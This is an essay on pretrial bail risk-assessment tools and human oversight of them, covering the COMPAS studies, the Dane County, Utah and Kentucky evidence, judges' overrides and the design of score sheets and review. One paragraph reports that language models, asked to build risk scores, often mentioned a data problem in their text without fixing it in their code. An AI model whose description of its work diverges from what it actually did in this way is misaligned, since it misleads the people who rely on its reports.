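Laboratory studies avoid the problem of hidden aims by asking people only for predictions. In 2018, Dressel and Farid gave online workers short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County and asked who would be arrested again within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and the workers did about as well. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using just two facts about each person matched COMPAS's accuracy.

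*Psychological AI* presents this as evidence that COMPAS, with its more than 130 variables, can't predict better than poorly paid workers with little or no experience of the task. But the workers, unlike judges, learned immediately after each prediction whether it was right. In later studies without immediate feedback, including one by Lin and colleagues (2020), people predicted considerably worse.

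Feedback probably helps because it teaches people the base rate. Suppose ten out of 100 defendants will be arrested again. A worker who overestimates the risk might flag 40 and correctly identify seven of the ten, which makes 36 errors (33 false positives and three false negatives). After seeing many cases end without an arrest, the same worker might flag only ten and correctly identify three, which makes 14 errors. The worker's accuracy rises from 64% to 86%, mostly because the worker flags fewer people. A bail judge may not learn what a released defendant did for months, if at all, and never learns what a detained defendant would have done.

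Accuracy of 65% is also only a modest improvement on always answering "no", which would have been right for 55% of the people in ProPublica's two-year data, the data the 2018 study drew on.

These experiments are a poor guide to judges in other ways too. The workers saw a few relevant facts in a tidy format, while judges must pick them out of police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments. That makes human predictions look more accurate than they would be in court. But the workers also had no legal experience and never saw the defendant, which could make human predictions look less accurate. The safest conclusion is that COMPAS's many inputs seem to add little to what age and criminal record alone can predict.

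### Language models as forecasters

A language model can read the police reports and lawyers' arguments that a points score doesn't use, so it might use some of the information that only judges now see. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well 2026 language models predict missed hearings or arrests before trial. The closest evidence, on predicting reoffending, isn't encouraging.

*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) compared language models with people and with COMPAS. On their own, the language models predicted no better than either, and their predictions were much closer to people's than to COMPAS's. They improved when the prompt included COMPAS scores or human decisions, and in some cases outperformed people. The researchers still considered them too inaccurate for practical use. Those models are now old and newer ones may do better, but if missed hearings and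 arrests depend as heavily on chance as Chouldechova and Lum believe, a more capable model can't predict much better from the same few facts.

A more recent paper, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), tested whether a language model given the records from an earlier sentencing trial could use its general knowledge of reoffending to improve predictions. The model's predictions explained none of the differences in reoffending that the ordinary variables had left unexplained. This is weak evidence against language models, because hardly anything in that dataset predicted reoffending, even criminal history.

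Future tests will need new cases, because the Broward County records, including the outcomes, have been public since 2016 and a language model may have been trained on them.

Several other bail-prediction systems forecast what the court will do. The Indian models described earlier, for example, predict rulings. *From Arraignment to Resolution* uses the same kind of neural network as a chatbot to predict which of 20 events, such as a bond or a guilty plea, will come next in a case. The network was trained on 2,533 cases from one US city and scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for informed guessing. Such predictions could help court observers spot unusual decisions, but they can't show whether a judge was right to release someone.

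Court staff might also ask a language model to build a risk score. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic account for the effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes. For example, a child who received help after a report of neglect may look low-risk in the data because the help worked. The equivalent mistake in bail would be to assume that people would reliably come to court on their own because guards had brought them there.

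Without specific guidance, the five newest models wrote code that dealt with the problem in 23% of child-welfare analyses, 2% of healthcare ones and 78% of employment ones. In 57% of the child-welfare analyses, they mentioned the problem in the text but did not fix it in the code, so someone who read only the text could have been misled. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of the code met the study's standard for correctness. That standard, like reweighting, assumes that no unrecorded fact influenced both the decision and the outcome.

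### From a simulated gain to a real one

The New York figures are for a hypothetical court in which everyone follows the model. Rambachan and Ludwig call their own version of this assumption a "thought exercise", because in practice judges would make the final decision. The cases are also more than a decade old, and in 2019 New York changed its rules on when judges can set bail. A model trained on those cases would now be applied to different defendants and used by different judges.

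Simulations are still useful for deciding what to try. The New York study gives a court good reason to check whether its own judges put too much weight on the current charge. If they do, the court could address this with training, a short checklist or software. The Bureau of Justice Assistance recommends piloting a model before adopting it. The gain depends on how judges respond to the model, and only a pilot can show that. If New York's judges had followed the model only when they already agreed with it, they would have jailed the same people as before, and missed hearings would not have fallen.

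## What happens when judges see the prediction

The most direct way to learn how judges respond to a score is to show it to them in some cases, withhold it in others, and compare the results.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County in Wisconsin ran such a trial with the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and software released the PSA report only for even-numbered cases, according to The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017). Whether a case number is odd or even is unrelated to the defendant's risk, so the two groups should have been alike apart from the report.

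*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a court commissioner chose between cash bail and release on a signature bond. The commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest in every case, and in even-numbered cases also had the PSA report, with its three scores and a recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 of these cases, using only each person's first arrest. People enter the trial again only if police rearrest them, which may depend on the commissioner's first decision (*Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility*, 2024).

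The commissioner's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of the cases where the report was withheld and in 75.5% of those where it was available, so providing the report raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The figure of about 70% doesn't measure how often the commissioner followed the PSA, because it comes from cases in which the commissioner never saw the report.

Where the PSA recommended cash bail, showing judges the report raised the share of defendants given cash bail from 43% to 52%. Where it recommended a signature bond, showing the report lowered that share from 15% to 11%. Because these shifts offset each other, the overall share barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%.

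Ben-Michael and colleagues then used the method for randomized trials described earlier to check whether the decisions had improved. They found no significant change in false positives (needless cash bail) or false negatives (signature bonds for people who went on to commit misconduct), whether misconduct meant missed hearings, new arrests or new arrests for violent crimes.

The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, and always following its recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail. For missed hearings, the commissioner's unaided decisions were clearly preferable to the PSA's if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly giving a signature bond. For violent arrests, the threshold was 0.35. These data therefore give no clear answer to a court that thinks a violent offence is ten times as bad as a needless cash bail, which is a ratio of 0.1.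 Llama 3, an openly available language model, did no better when Ben-Michael and colleagues gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to decide. It was also harsher than the commissioner.

The best rule they found for when to show the report would limit it to people with fairly high scores on both scales and a violence flag. This would reduce the error rate for new arrests by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the report.

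### What a trial of this size can miss

The PSA could have had an effect even though the trial found no significant change. Each group had about 945 cases, and a quarter of all defendants had a new arrest. With groups of that size, chance alone can produce a gap of up to four percentage points, so the PSA could have cut new arrests from 25% to 22% without the trial detecting it. Arrests for violent crimes were rarer, at 5%, and the trial could have failed to detect even a one-third reduction in them.

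The score can reduce errors only where it changes a decision, and the net change was about six decisions per 100 cases. If four of those six changes were right and two were wrong, errors would fall by two per 100 cases. That would matter a great deal to the people affected, but 1,891 cases are too few to detect it reliably.

Another limitation is that one commissioner heard the vast majority of the cases, so the trial mostly tested how one person used the PSA. Seeing the PSA's nine factors in every second case may also have led the commissioner to give them the same weight in the other cases, which would have made the two groups more alike and hidden part of the effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to the score in different ways, and examines how their responses can bias a trial's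 estimate.

### The full results and a second trial in Utah

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), which gave the final results in January 2024, reports that the PSA shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA report was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of that difference. There was no significant change in missed hearings, new arrests, violent arrests, days in jail or racial fairness.

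New arrests occurred in 28% of cases with the report and 27% without it. The interim data covered around 40% of the cases enrolled, so the full trial had roughly 4,700. With that many cases, the result is compatible with anything from about 1.5 percentage points fewer new arrests to 3.5 points more, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but are certain of neither. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, say, low cash bail. If so, moving 13 more people in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail would stop fewer than one of them from misbehaving.

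If the second explanation is right, both of the commissioner's options lead to nearly the same behaviour, so even perfect predictions couldn't reduce misconduct much. They could still spare people who would have complied anyway from having to find the money.

The same research group ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, and *Triage Score* analyses 9,855 first arrests from it. Utah judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing, and the PSA was in the file for about half of the defendants. Their decisions were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. When the PSA recommended release without bail, the published figures imply that judges set cash bail for about 80% of defendants if they didn't see the recommendation and 72% if they did.

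| | Dane County, not shown | Dane County, shown | Utah, not shown | Utah, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | 81.7% | 76.4% |
| New arrest | 27% | 28% | 16% | 17% |

The new-arrest figures for Dane County come from the full trial, and the other figures come from the interim data. The Utah arrest rates cover two years and were calculated from the published subgroups.

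When judges saw the PSA, their agreement with it rose by about six percentage points in both places. In Utah, most disagreements were cases in which the judge wanted cash bail and the PSA did not recommend it, so the change led to more release. About five more people in every 100 avoided cash bail. New arrests rose by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance, though a true rise of two points is also possible.

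Whether Utah's decisions improved depends on how one values the outcomes. In *Triage Score*, the case for showing the PSA generally gets stronger as the assumed harm of cash bail rises. Under other assumed values, the data don't favour either policy. Bleeding Heartland (2019), an Iowa political website, describes plans for trials in Polk and Linn Counties, but no results seem to be public.

### Kentucky's early gains

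In June 2011, a new Kentucky policy required judges across the state to consider a risk score and recommended that they not set money bail for people with low or moderate risk. According to The Intercept (2020), a 2018 study by Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. But judges gradually returned to their earlier practices, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the gain had disappeared. A one-year pilot could therefore make a tool look more effective than it will be in the long run.

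Kentucky's judges already had access to the risk scores before June 2011, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. If judges use a tool only for information, adding a recommendation to a score they already have should not change their decisions.

Albright compared cases just below the line between moderate and high risk, which got the lenient recommendation, with cases just above it, which didn't. Suppose the share without money bail rose from 40% to 58% just below the line and from 40% to 42% just above it. Other changes in Kentucky that year should have affected both groups about equally, so the recommendation would account for the 16-point difference between the two increases, a 40% rise relative to the starting share.

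In the real data, the increase for these borderline cases was around 40%. Some of it might have come from judges who had ignored the scores until they had to look at them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the scores in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she put the effect of the recommendation alone at 30% to 40%. She also checked people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a score to see that these people are low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

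Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. This would counteract the pressure to detain that comes from highly visible false negatives. But judges might also have followed the recommendation because they thought it reflected what the legislature wanted. And if protection from blame was the main reason, it is unclear why the effect faded, since the recommendation should have protected judges as much in 2016 as in 2011. Albright's data end in 2013 and can't settle this.

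On either explanation, whoever writes the local grid of recommendations has a good deal of power over bail decisions.

### The same score, followed unevenly

In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2023) found that Kentucky's recommendation also widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. She traced this to differences in how closely individual judges followed the recommendation.

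An invented example shows how this can happen even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Two judges each see 100 people with the same score, and before the recommendation is introduced, both release 40% of them without money bail. Afterwards, the first judge releases 90% and the second 50%. If the first judge's defendants are 80 white and 20 Black people, and the second's are 20 white and 80 Black, the release rate becomes 82% for white defendants and 58% for Black defendants. Release rates rose for both groups, but a gap of 24 percentage points opened between them. Individual judges may also have followed the advice more readily for white defendants, which would widen the gap.

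Differences between judges are similarly large in other courts. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the advice often did so because they gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. The judge's age, previous job and area explained some of the variation, but the researchers could not explain half of it with anything they knew about the judges. *Judging Risk* reports that judges in Virginia also vary widely in their use of a tool at sentencing.

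The judges who followed the advice most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, but reoffending did not differ between the people assigned to the two groups. Anwar and colleagues also found that racial disparities in detention shrank as judges followed the advice more. This is compatible with the Kentucky result. In the invented example, the gap widened because only one judge fully followed the advice, and it would vanish if both judges released 90%.

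### Which overrides help

An override is a judge's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. The main reason for keeping a judge in charge is to allow overrides, since the judge may have information that the tool lacks. Angelova and colleagues, whose method for filling in missing outcomes was described earlier, measured whether overrides made decisions more accurate in the mid-Atlantic city they studied.

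Judges there paid attention to the tool, since release rates fell sharply at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention. But they also often overrode it, for people with both low and high scores. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate.

On average, overrides raised the rate of pretrial misconduct among released people by 2.4 percentage points. For every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. If the tool had selected which 830 to release, about 112 would have committed misconduct.

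Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the tool, a figure they keep in the journal version of the study. In the 2023 version, nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden the tool at random. The city's averages are consistent with this, but are too uncertain to prove much alone. The expected rate among people released by lottery would be the estimated base rate of 14.7%, which is lower than the 15.9% among those the judges released.

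The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. They seem to have differed from the other judges in how they used information that the tool didn't have. They overrode the tool no less often than the others, for people with similar scores and records, and were neither stricter nor more lenient.

To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the recorded facts, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so what they added in particular cases was useful. The weaker judges did worse than their model and would have made better decisions by following their usual pattern consistently.

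Several specific differences emerged:

- The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to more informative ones.
- They set money bail more often, and did worse among the people released on it, possibly because it released some risky people and held some safe ones.
- After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk people in unrelated cases. This didn't measurably lower misconduct rates.
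- In a survey about setting money bail, they placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race. The better judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling. If treatment works, their released defendants would commit less misconduct even if these judges were no better at predicting who was risky. Their skill might instead be in choosing conditions, which would be just as valuable to a court but would call for different training.

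In the 2022 version, Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The weaker judges had larger racial gaps in release than the tool would have produced, so they weren't giving up accuracy for racial equality. The better judges generally had smaller gaps than the tool would have produced.

The result for judges as a whole is fairly robust. It was similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost. The evidence on what distinguishes the best judges is weaker. Angelova and colleagues found that the best 10% were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the city had only 62 judges, so that group is about six people, which is too few to guide a court's choice of judges.

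Because every judge saw the recommendations, the study also can't show whether the city would be better off without its tool. Judges who make poor overrides might make even worse decisions without it.

### When officials almost always agree

American judges often override these tools. When shown the PSA's recommendation, they departed from it in about a quarter of cases in Dane County and half in Utah. Prosecutors in Jinhua, China, seem to override their software, Xiaozhi, very rarely. They use it before deciding whether to approve an arrest, which in China usually means custody until trial. Its reported adoption rate is 99.7%, but no official or scholarly evaluation seems to explain how this rate was calculated, or whether it includes cases in which a prosecutor edited the advice before accepting it.

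Even if the 99.7% adoption rate is exact, it doesn't show that the advice is good or prove automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should count against it. In Dane County, the commissioner agreed with the PSA 70% of the time even without seeing it. If Jinhua's prosecutors would have reached the same decision as the software in 990 of every 1,000 cases anyway, the advice changed at most seven decisions. If they would have agreed in only 700, it changed 297.

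It also doesn't show why the prosecutors agreed. They may have checked the file and found the advice sound, or been too busy to read the file. They may also have agreed because they would have to explain a departure to a superior, or because the software offers the kind of protection from blame that Albright describes. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could withhold the advice in randomly chosen cases, as Dane County did, or record each prosecutor's view before showing them the advice. Either method would show how much the advice changes decisions, but the researcher would still need evidence about the suspects to tell whether the changes were for the better.

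The adoption rate limits how many errors human review can catch. Prosecutors who adopt 99.7% of recommendations reject three in every 1,000. If 20 of those 1,000 recommendations were wrong, at least 17 of the errors would get through, however carefully the prosecutors read the files. A rate that high is reassuring only if independent evidence shows that the software is hardly ever wrong.

### Relying too much and too little

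A low adoption rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and two judges each override 20, a rate of 20%. The first judge overrides exactly the 20 wrong ones and gets every case right. The second overrides 20 at random, which on average means 16 right recommendations and four wrong ones. This judge gets only 68 cases right, fewer than the 80 from following every recommendation. Angelova and colleagues found that, in practice, better and weaker judges overrode the tool they studied about equally often.

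In American bail courts, there is better evidence that judges rely too little on the tool than that they rely on it too much. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have made more accurate decisions by following it more, and the judges Anwar and colleagues studied could apparently have released more people without increasing reoffending. Both findings apply only where the tool predicts reasonably well. In Dane County, where it didn't, the commissioner was right to be wary of it.

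There is less evidence that judges rely too much on the tool. None of these studies measured automation bias directly, which would require cases where the tool was wrong and the judge had good reason to know it. The closest evidence is Albright's finding that judges became more lenient toward people with no risk factors, although the recommendation gave them almost no new information. The advice was probably sound in those cases, but a judge who follows good advice without learning anything from it might follow bad advice in the same way. Override rates would then be low even where the tool was wrong.

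Requiring every judge to follow the tool would therefore have very different effects in different courts. In the mid-Atlantic city, it would improve most judges' decisions but prevent about six judges from making useful overrides. In Dane County, it would impose cash bail on more people who would have returned to court and committed no crimes without bail.

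## Designing human review that can correct the model

A court that keeps its judges in charge of a tool has to decide what their review is supposed to achieve. The usual case for human review rests on four claims:

- the judge knows facts that the model lacks;
- someone has to answer for the decision;
- the accused has a right to an individual hearing and to reasons;
- people must be able to challenge errors and get them corrected.

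Judges' access to extra facts supports human review only if it makes their decisions more accurate, and it counts against review if it makes them worse. But even if the judge predicted no better than the tool, someone would still have to answer for the decision, and the accused would still deserve a hearing. Correcting an error after a challenge treats the accused fairly and can also make the decision more accurate.

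### Whether the judge's extra facts help

The evidence on overrides is discouraging. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 90% of judges did worse than the tool. But those judges had little chance to learn anything new, because they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or a lawyer. They announced the decision over a video link in a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The study is therefore strong evidence against overrides based on paperwork, but weaker evidence against those that follow a proper hearing.

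Pretrial officers advised these judges to depart from the tool in about 8% of cases, and nearly all of those recommendations were to detain the defendant.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives a more general reason to doubt that human review can correct a model. Governments adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making a prediction. Green also cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a score.

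A judge can still notice that a missed hearing on the record belongs to someone else, even if the model forecasts better. In one encouraging case that Green mentions, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the erroneous scores from a child-welfare tool. Review seems more promising for catching wrong or outdated facts than for second-guessing a forecast based on correct ones.

### Reasons that hold even if judges predict badly

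Unlike a points table, a judge can be made to explain a decision, but Green worries that this puts the blame on the wrong person. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the staff who had used it, even though the companies and the chief had chosen to put it into use. In a bail court, the judge should answer for the decision in the case, and officials should answer for buying the tool and writing the local grid.

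The argument for a hearing comes from research on how people experience legal procedures. *Machine learning in bail decisions and judges' trustworthiness* (Morin-Martel, 2023) draws on studies in which people cared about fair treatment as well as the result, and were more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if they thought the process was fair. Fair treatment includes "voice", a real opportunity to put one's side of the case. Morin-Martel argues that a hearing can't provide voice if the judge gives it very little weight compared with the score. By that standard, judges who decide before the hearing don't provide voice either.

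A fair hearing is little comfort to someone jailed needlessly. If following the tool would have meant release, most people in that position would surely prefer the tool. The chance to be heard matters much more when a court is about to detain someone than when it is about to release them, so it is a good reason to require a hearing before detention but a weak reason to delay a release.

The right to challenge errors matters most at the first hearing, because defendants may be unable to correct them later. Morin-Martel explains that in Canada a defendant who wants a bail decision overturned must show a legal error or a material change in circumstances, not just that the judge misread the evidence.

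### How much the score should decide

The mid-Atlantic results seem to support making most judges follow the tool while leaving the best 10% free to depart from it. Angelova and colleagues raise the question of how to constrain the least skilled judges, but a court would first have to identify them. Skill does persist to some extent, and a judge whose earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one percentage point worse than the tool's was, on average, 0.69 points worse in later cases. But the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to rely on, so a court that used them would bind some good judges and leave some bad ones free. A binding score would also prevent a judge from acting on a threat to a witness, which the common tools don't predict.

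One way to keep the score advisory is to warn judges only when their decision strongly conflicts with the tool's assessment, as Morin-Martel proposes. Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested a similar warning in a draft of their New York study, for when a judge is about to release a high-risk defendant, like the alarm in a car that drifts out of its lane. Morin-Martel points out that these warnings alone could only increase detention, and adds one for when a judge is about to detain someone with a very low risk. The comparison with a car is imperfect, as Morin-Martel concedes, because a judge can't check a warning as quickly as a driver can look at the road.

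One option is to keep the model out of the courtroom. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a Baltimore non-profit, once promoted risk scores as a replacement for cash bail. It helped persuade New Jersey to adopt them in 2014 and helped them spread to most states, according to *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't* (Simonite, 2020). In February 2020 it came out against them, writing "We made a mistake" in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020).

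The institute now held that the tools rest on data shaped by structural racism and deepen racial inequality. Some places that had followed its advice released many more people, but many others did not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups. It had always opposed using scores to detain people, and now also opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews and electronic tags. In place of the tools, it wanted police to issue more citations instead of making arrests, courts to hold full detention hearings for a limited number of serious charges, and local services to help people with needs such as transport and treatment.

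In *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle present a statement by 27 researchers, who object that many tools define flight and danger too broadly to match the risks judges must legally consider.

*The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, which grew out of an open letter to the institute, replies that the tools can reduce detention for people of colour and white people alike "when their results are actually used". That condition matters because American judges often override the tools. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) says it is unclear whether the tools typically bring large and lasting reductions in jailing, and Kentucky's fading gains are a reason for caution. The institute's experience is good evidence that adopting a tool isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether the places that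 released more people would have done so without one.

Green would let agencies adopt these tools, but he doesn't trust human review to make them safe. He would first require an agency to publish evidence that the tool improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works, and then to get public approval. In 41 policies on human oversight from around the world, he found 20 that restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 that stress human discretion, and seven that call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. He argues that such rules can legitimise a flawed tool, because officials who would never let it decide alone feel safe using it once a person has to sign off. If a tool needs constant overriding, he says, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

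Green's criticism applies most strongly to a court whose only safeguard is that judges may disagree with the score. It would apply less to a court that had run a trial like Dane County's and acted on the results. But that trial took years, and a small county may never have enough cases to run its own.

### Letting a score release people but never detain them

A court can release people with low scores without a hearing but require one before detaining anyone. A high score then means only that the person sees a judge, as everyone did before. This fits the argument that defendants should be heard, since the people released without a hearing are those who need one least. R Street Institute's proposal for staff to release eligible people before the first hearing could work this way.

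In the mid-Atlantic data, the tool recommended releasing about 840 of every 1,000 defendants, and judges detained about 100 of them anyway. The averages that Angelova and colleagues publish suggest that about 116 would have committed misconduct if the court had released all 840, compared with about 106 among the 740 whom judges did release. Releasing all 840 would therefore have spared 100 people from detention, and about ten more defendants would have committed misconduct, though the true increase could be anywhere from zero to a little over 20. A more cautious court could start with the quarter of defendants whom the tool recommended releasing without any conditions.

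The rule would also free up time. Suppose a court gives 1,000 people five minutes each. If 400 of them go home without a hearing, the other 600 can have more than eight minutes each.

Automatic release is risky when criminal records are missing, because a missing record usually lowers a person's score. *Triage Score* explains that the PSA software in Utah couldn't read some records from other states, so officials left the people affected out of the trial. A release rule would need a similar check. A court might also exclude cases where the defendant is accused of threatening a particular person. One judge who uses the PSA called it "totally, totally not valid for domestic violence cases" in an interview for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* by Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022).

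People with high scores could also end up worse off. Once the court has released people rated low-risk, a judge may assume that everyone still detained is dangerous. And if unequal policing has raised one group's scores, members of that group will more often wait in jail for a hearing. The court should therefore hold those hearings quickly and record how long each group waits.

### Whether the judge decides before seeing the score

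Several researchers recommend that people record their own view before they see a machine's advice. To test this, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 volunteers to judge a defendant's guilt in three invented cases, using witness statements, in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. The volunteers were also given an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, which was wrong in the last case.

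Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's answer, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group saw the AI's wrong answer and could revise their verdict, only 43% ended up right. That was not significantly better than the 34% of the other group who corrected the AI while its answer was on the screen. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, the benefit of judging first also disappeared once people saw the wrong answer.

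Few people in the first experiment simply adopted the AI's mistake, but more than 40% of each group chose "medium" when they could confirm or change its answer. A bail judge who compromised in the same way might order a curfew for someone who would otherwise have been released without conditions.

These volunteers weren't judges, and they were assessing guilt rather than risk. In a more relevant experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, people estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested. Those who made an estimate both before and after seeing the tool's advice were the most accurate. Recording a first view therefore seems worthwhile, but the court has to decide how to use it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that when the person and the AI disagree, someone else should make the final decision.

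Sending every disagreement to a second judge would be expensive, since judges in the mid-Atlantic city departed from the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases. A court could limit second reviews to cases in which the judge wants to detain someone the tool recommends releasing, about 10% of cases there. It could also ask for a written explanation whenever a judge changes a decision from release to detention after seeing the score.

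For human review to correct the model, the software should first show the judge the charge and the record, and reveal the score only after the judge has entered a decision. The court could then also count how often judges change their decisions after seeing the score.

### What the score sheet should show

A risk score can appear as a category, a probability or a recommendation. The Pretrial Justice Institute objects in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) that the tools label people "risky" even when their odds of success are high. In Multnomah County, for instance, most people with the worst failure-to-appear score came to court every time. A score sheet there could instead read: "Of 100 people here with this score, 43 missed a hearing and 57 did not." It should give separate figures for new arrests and violent arrests, so that a high risk of missing court isn't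 mistaken for a high risk of violence.

A recommendation printed with the score can sway judges beyond the score itself, as it did in Kentucky. If the court prints one, the sheet should identify the officials who wrote the grid used to produce it.

Judges use the same sheet in different ways. Yacoby and colleagues asked eight state judges who already used the PSA to think aloud as they decided invented cases. Most paid more attention to the charge and the risk factors than to the scores. One said of the recommendations, "I never look at these." Another accepted the scores at either extreme but examined the individual factors when a score was 3, 4 or 5. A third had been asked to follow the recommendations while officials evaluated the tool, although the PSA's developer says judges are free to depart from them.

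The sheet should also state how uncertain the figures are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists showing a range instead of a single number as a known way to improve review. If the 43% came from 200 past defendants, the range would be roughly 36% to 50%. That range describes uncertainty about the group, and even a judge who knew the group's rate exactly couldn't tell from it which individuals would miss court. The sheet should also warn the judge if records from other states may be missing.

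It is hard to explain the score in a way that helps judges. To convey how sensitive the tool was, Yacoby and colleagues showed the judges which single changes to a defendant's record would have changed the recommendation, such as one missed hearing instead of two. The judges first mistook these changes for new facts about the defendant, which in a real case could have led them to jail someone over a conviction that didn't exist. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them. Green cites other studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

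Showing what produced each point in the score may be more useful. Utah's PSA printout lists the past events behind each factor, so the judge and the defence lawyer can check them.

### Reasons, time and feedback

Some agencies require staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. If agreeing with the tool requires no explanation, a busy judge has an incentive to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. To save time, a court could require only a single line when the judge follows a recommendation to release, and a full reason for every detention and every override, whether harsher or more lenient.

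The reviewer's reason should include a fact, its source and an explanation of why the fact changes the risk or matters legally. A lawyer can dispute "The defendant's sister says he has bought a ticket for Friday", but "serious charge" is too vague, especially as judges in New York seem to have given the charge too much weight.

A judge can find such facts only with enough time and access to the file. In Utah's paper reviews, judges had the charges, an officer's account of a paragraph or two, and any criminal history they chose to look up. A judge with only these papers can spot an inconsistency in them, but can't learn that a defendant missed court because she was in hospital.

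Judges also need to know how their decisions turned out. Feedback on released defendants alone could lead them to jail more people, so the court should also give them its estimate of needless detentions.

Individual judges' results are too noisy to rank them. The average judge in the mid-Atlantic study decided about 610 cases in three and a half years and released about 500 people. If 16% of those released committed misconduct, chance alone could move the judge's rate by about three percentage points in either direction, more than the 2.4 points by which overrides raised misconduct on average.

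Pooling cases by the reason for the override would give clearer results. Suppose judges release 200 people with high scores because earlier court notices went to the wrong address. If their scores predict that 43% will miss a hearing but only 20% do, the reason is a good one, and the developer might add it to the tool. If 43% do miss a hearing, judges should stop relying on that reason.

### One case, reviewed twice

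In this invented case, police arrest a 34-year-old woman for shoplifting. She has one misdemeanor conviction, and 23 months ago she missed two hearings in that earlier case. On the PSA, the missed hearings add four points to her failure-to-appear total and the conviction adds one. Five points convert to a score of 5 out of 6. If police had arrested her five weeks later, the missed hearings would have been more than two years old. Together they would have added only one point, and her score would have been 3. The county's grid recommends $1,000 cash bail for a score of 5, and she can't pay it.

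In a nominal review, the judge opens the report before the hearing, sees the score of 5 and enters the recommended bail. The hearing lasts three minutes, and nobody asks about the defendant's missed hearings. The judge writes "risk of failure to appear" as the reason, and the defendant stays in jail. The court can truthfully say that a human was in charge, because a judge made the decision and was free to override the tool.

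In a real review, the judge first reads the charge and the record without seeing the score, and enters "release with text reminders". The software then shows the score, the recommendation, and the two missed hearings that account for four of the five points. Because the recommendation differs from the judge's entry, the judge asks about those dates at the hearing. The defence lawyer says that the woman was homeless at the time, and the old file shows that both notices came back undelivered. She now has a fixed address and a working phone. The judge releases her with reminders and writes: "Both absences followed undelivered notices. Address and phone number confirmed today."

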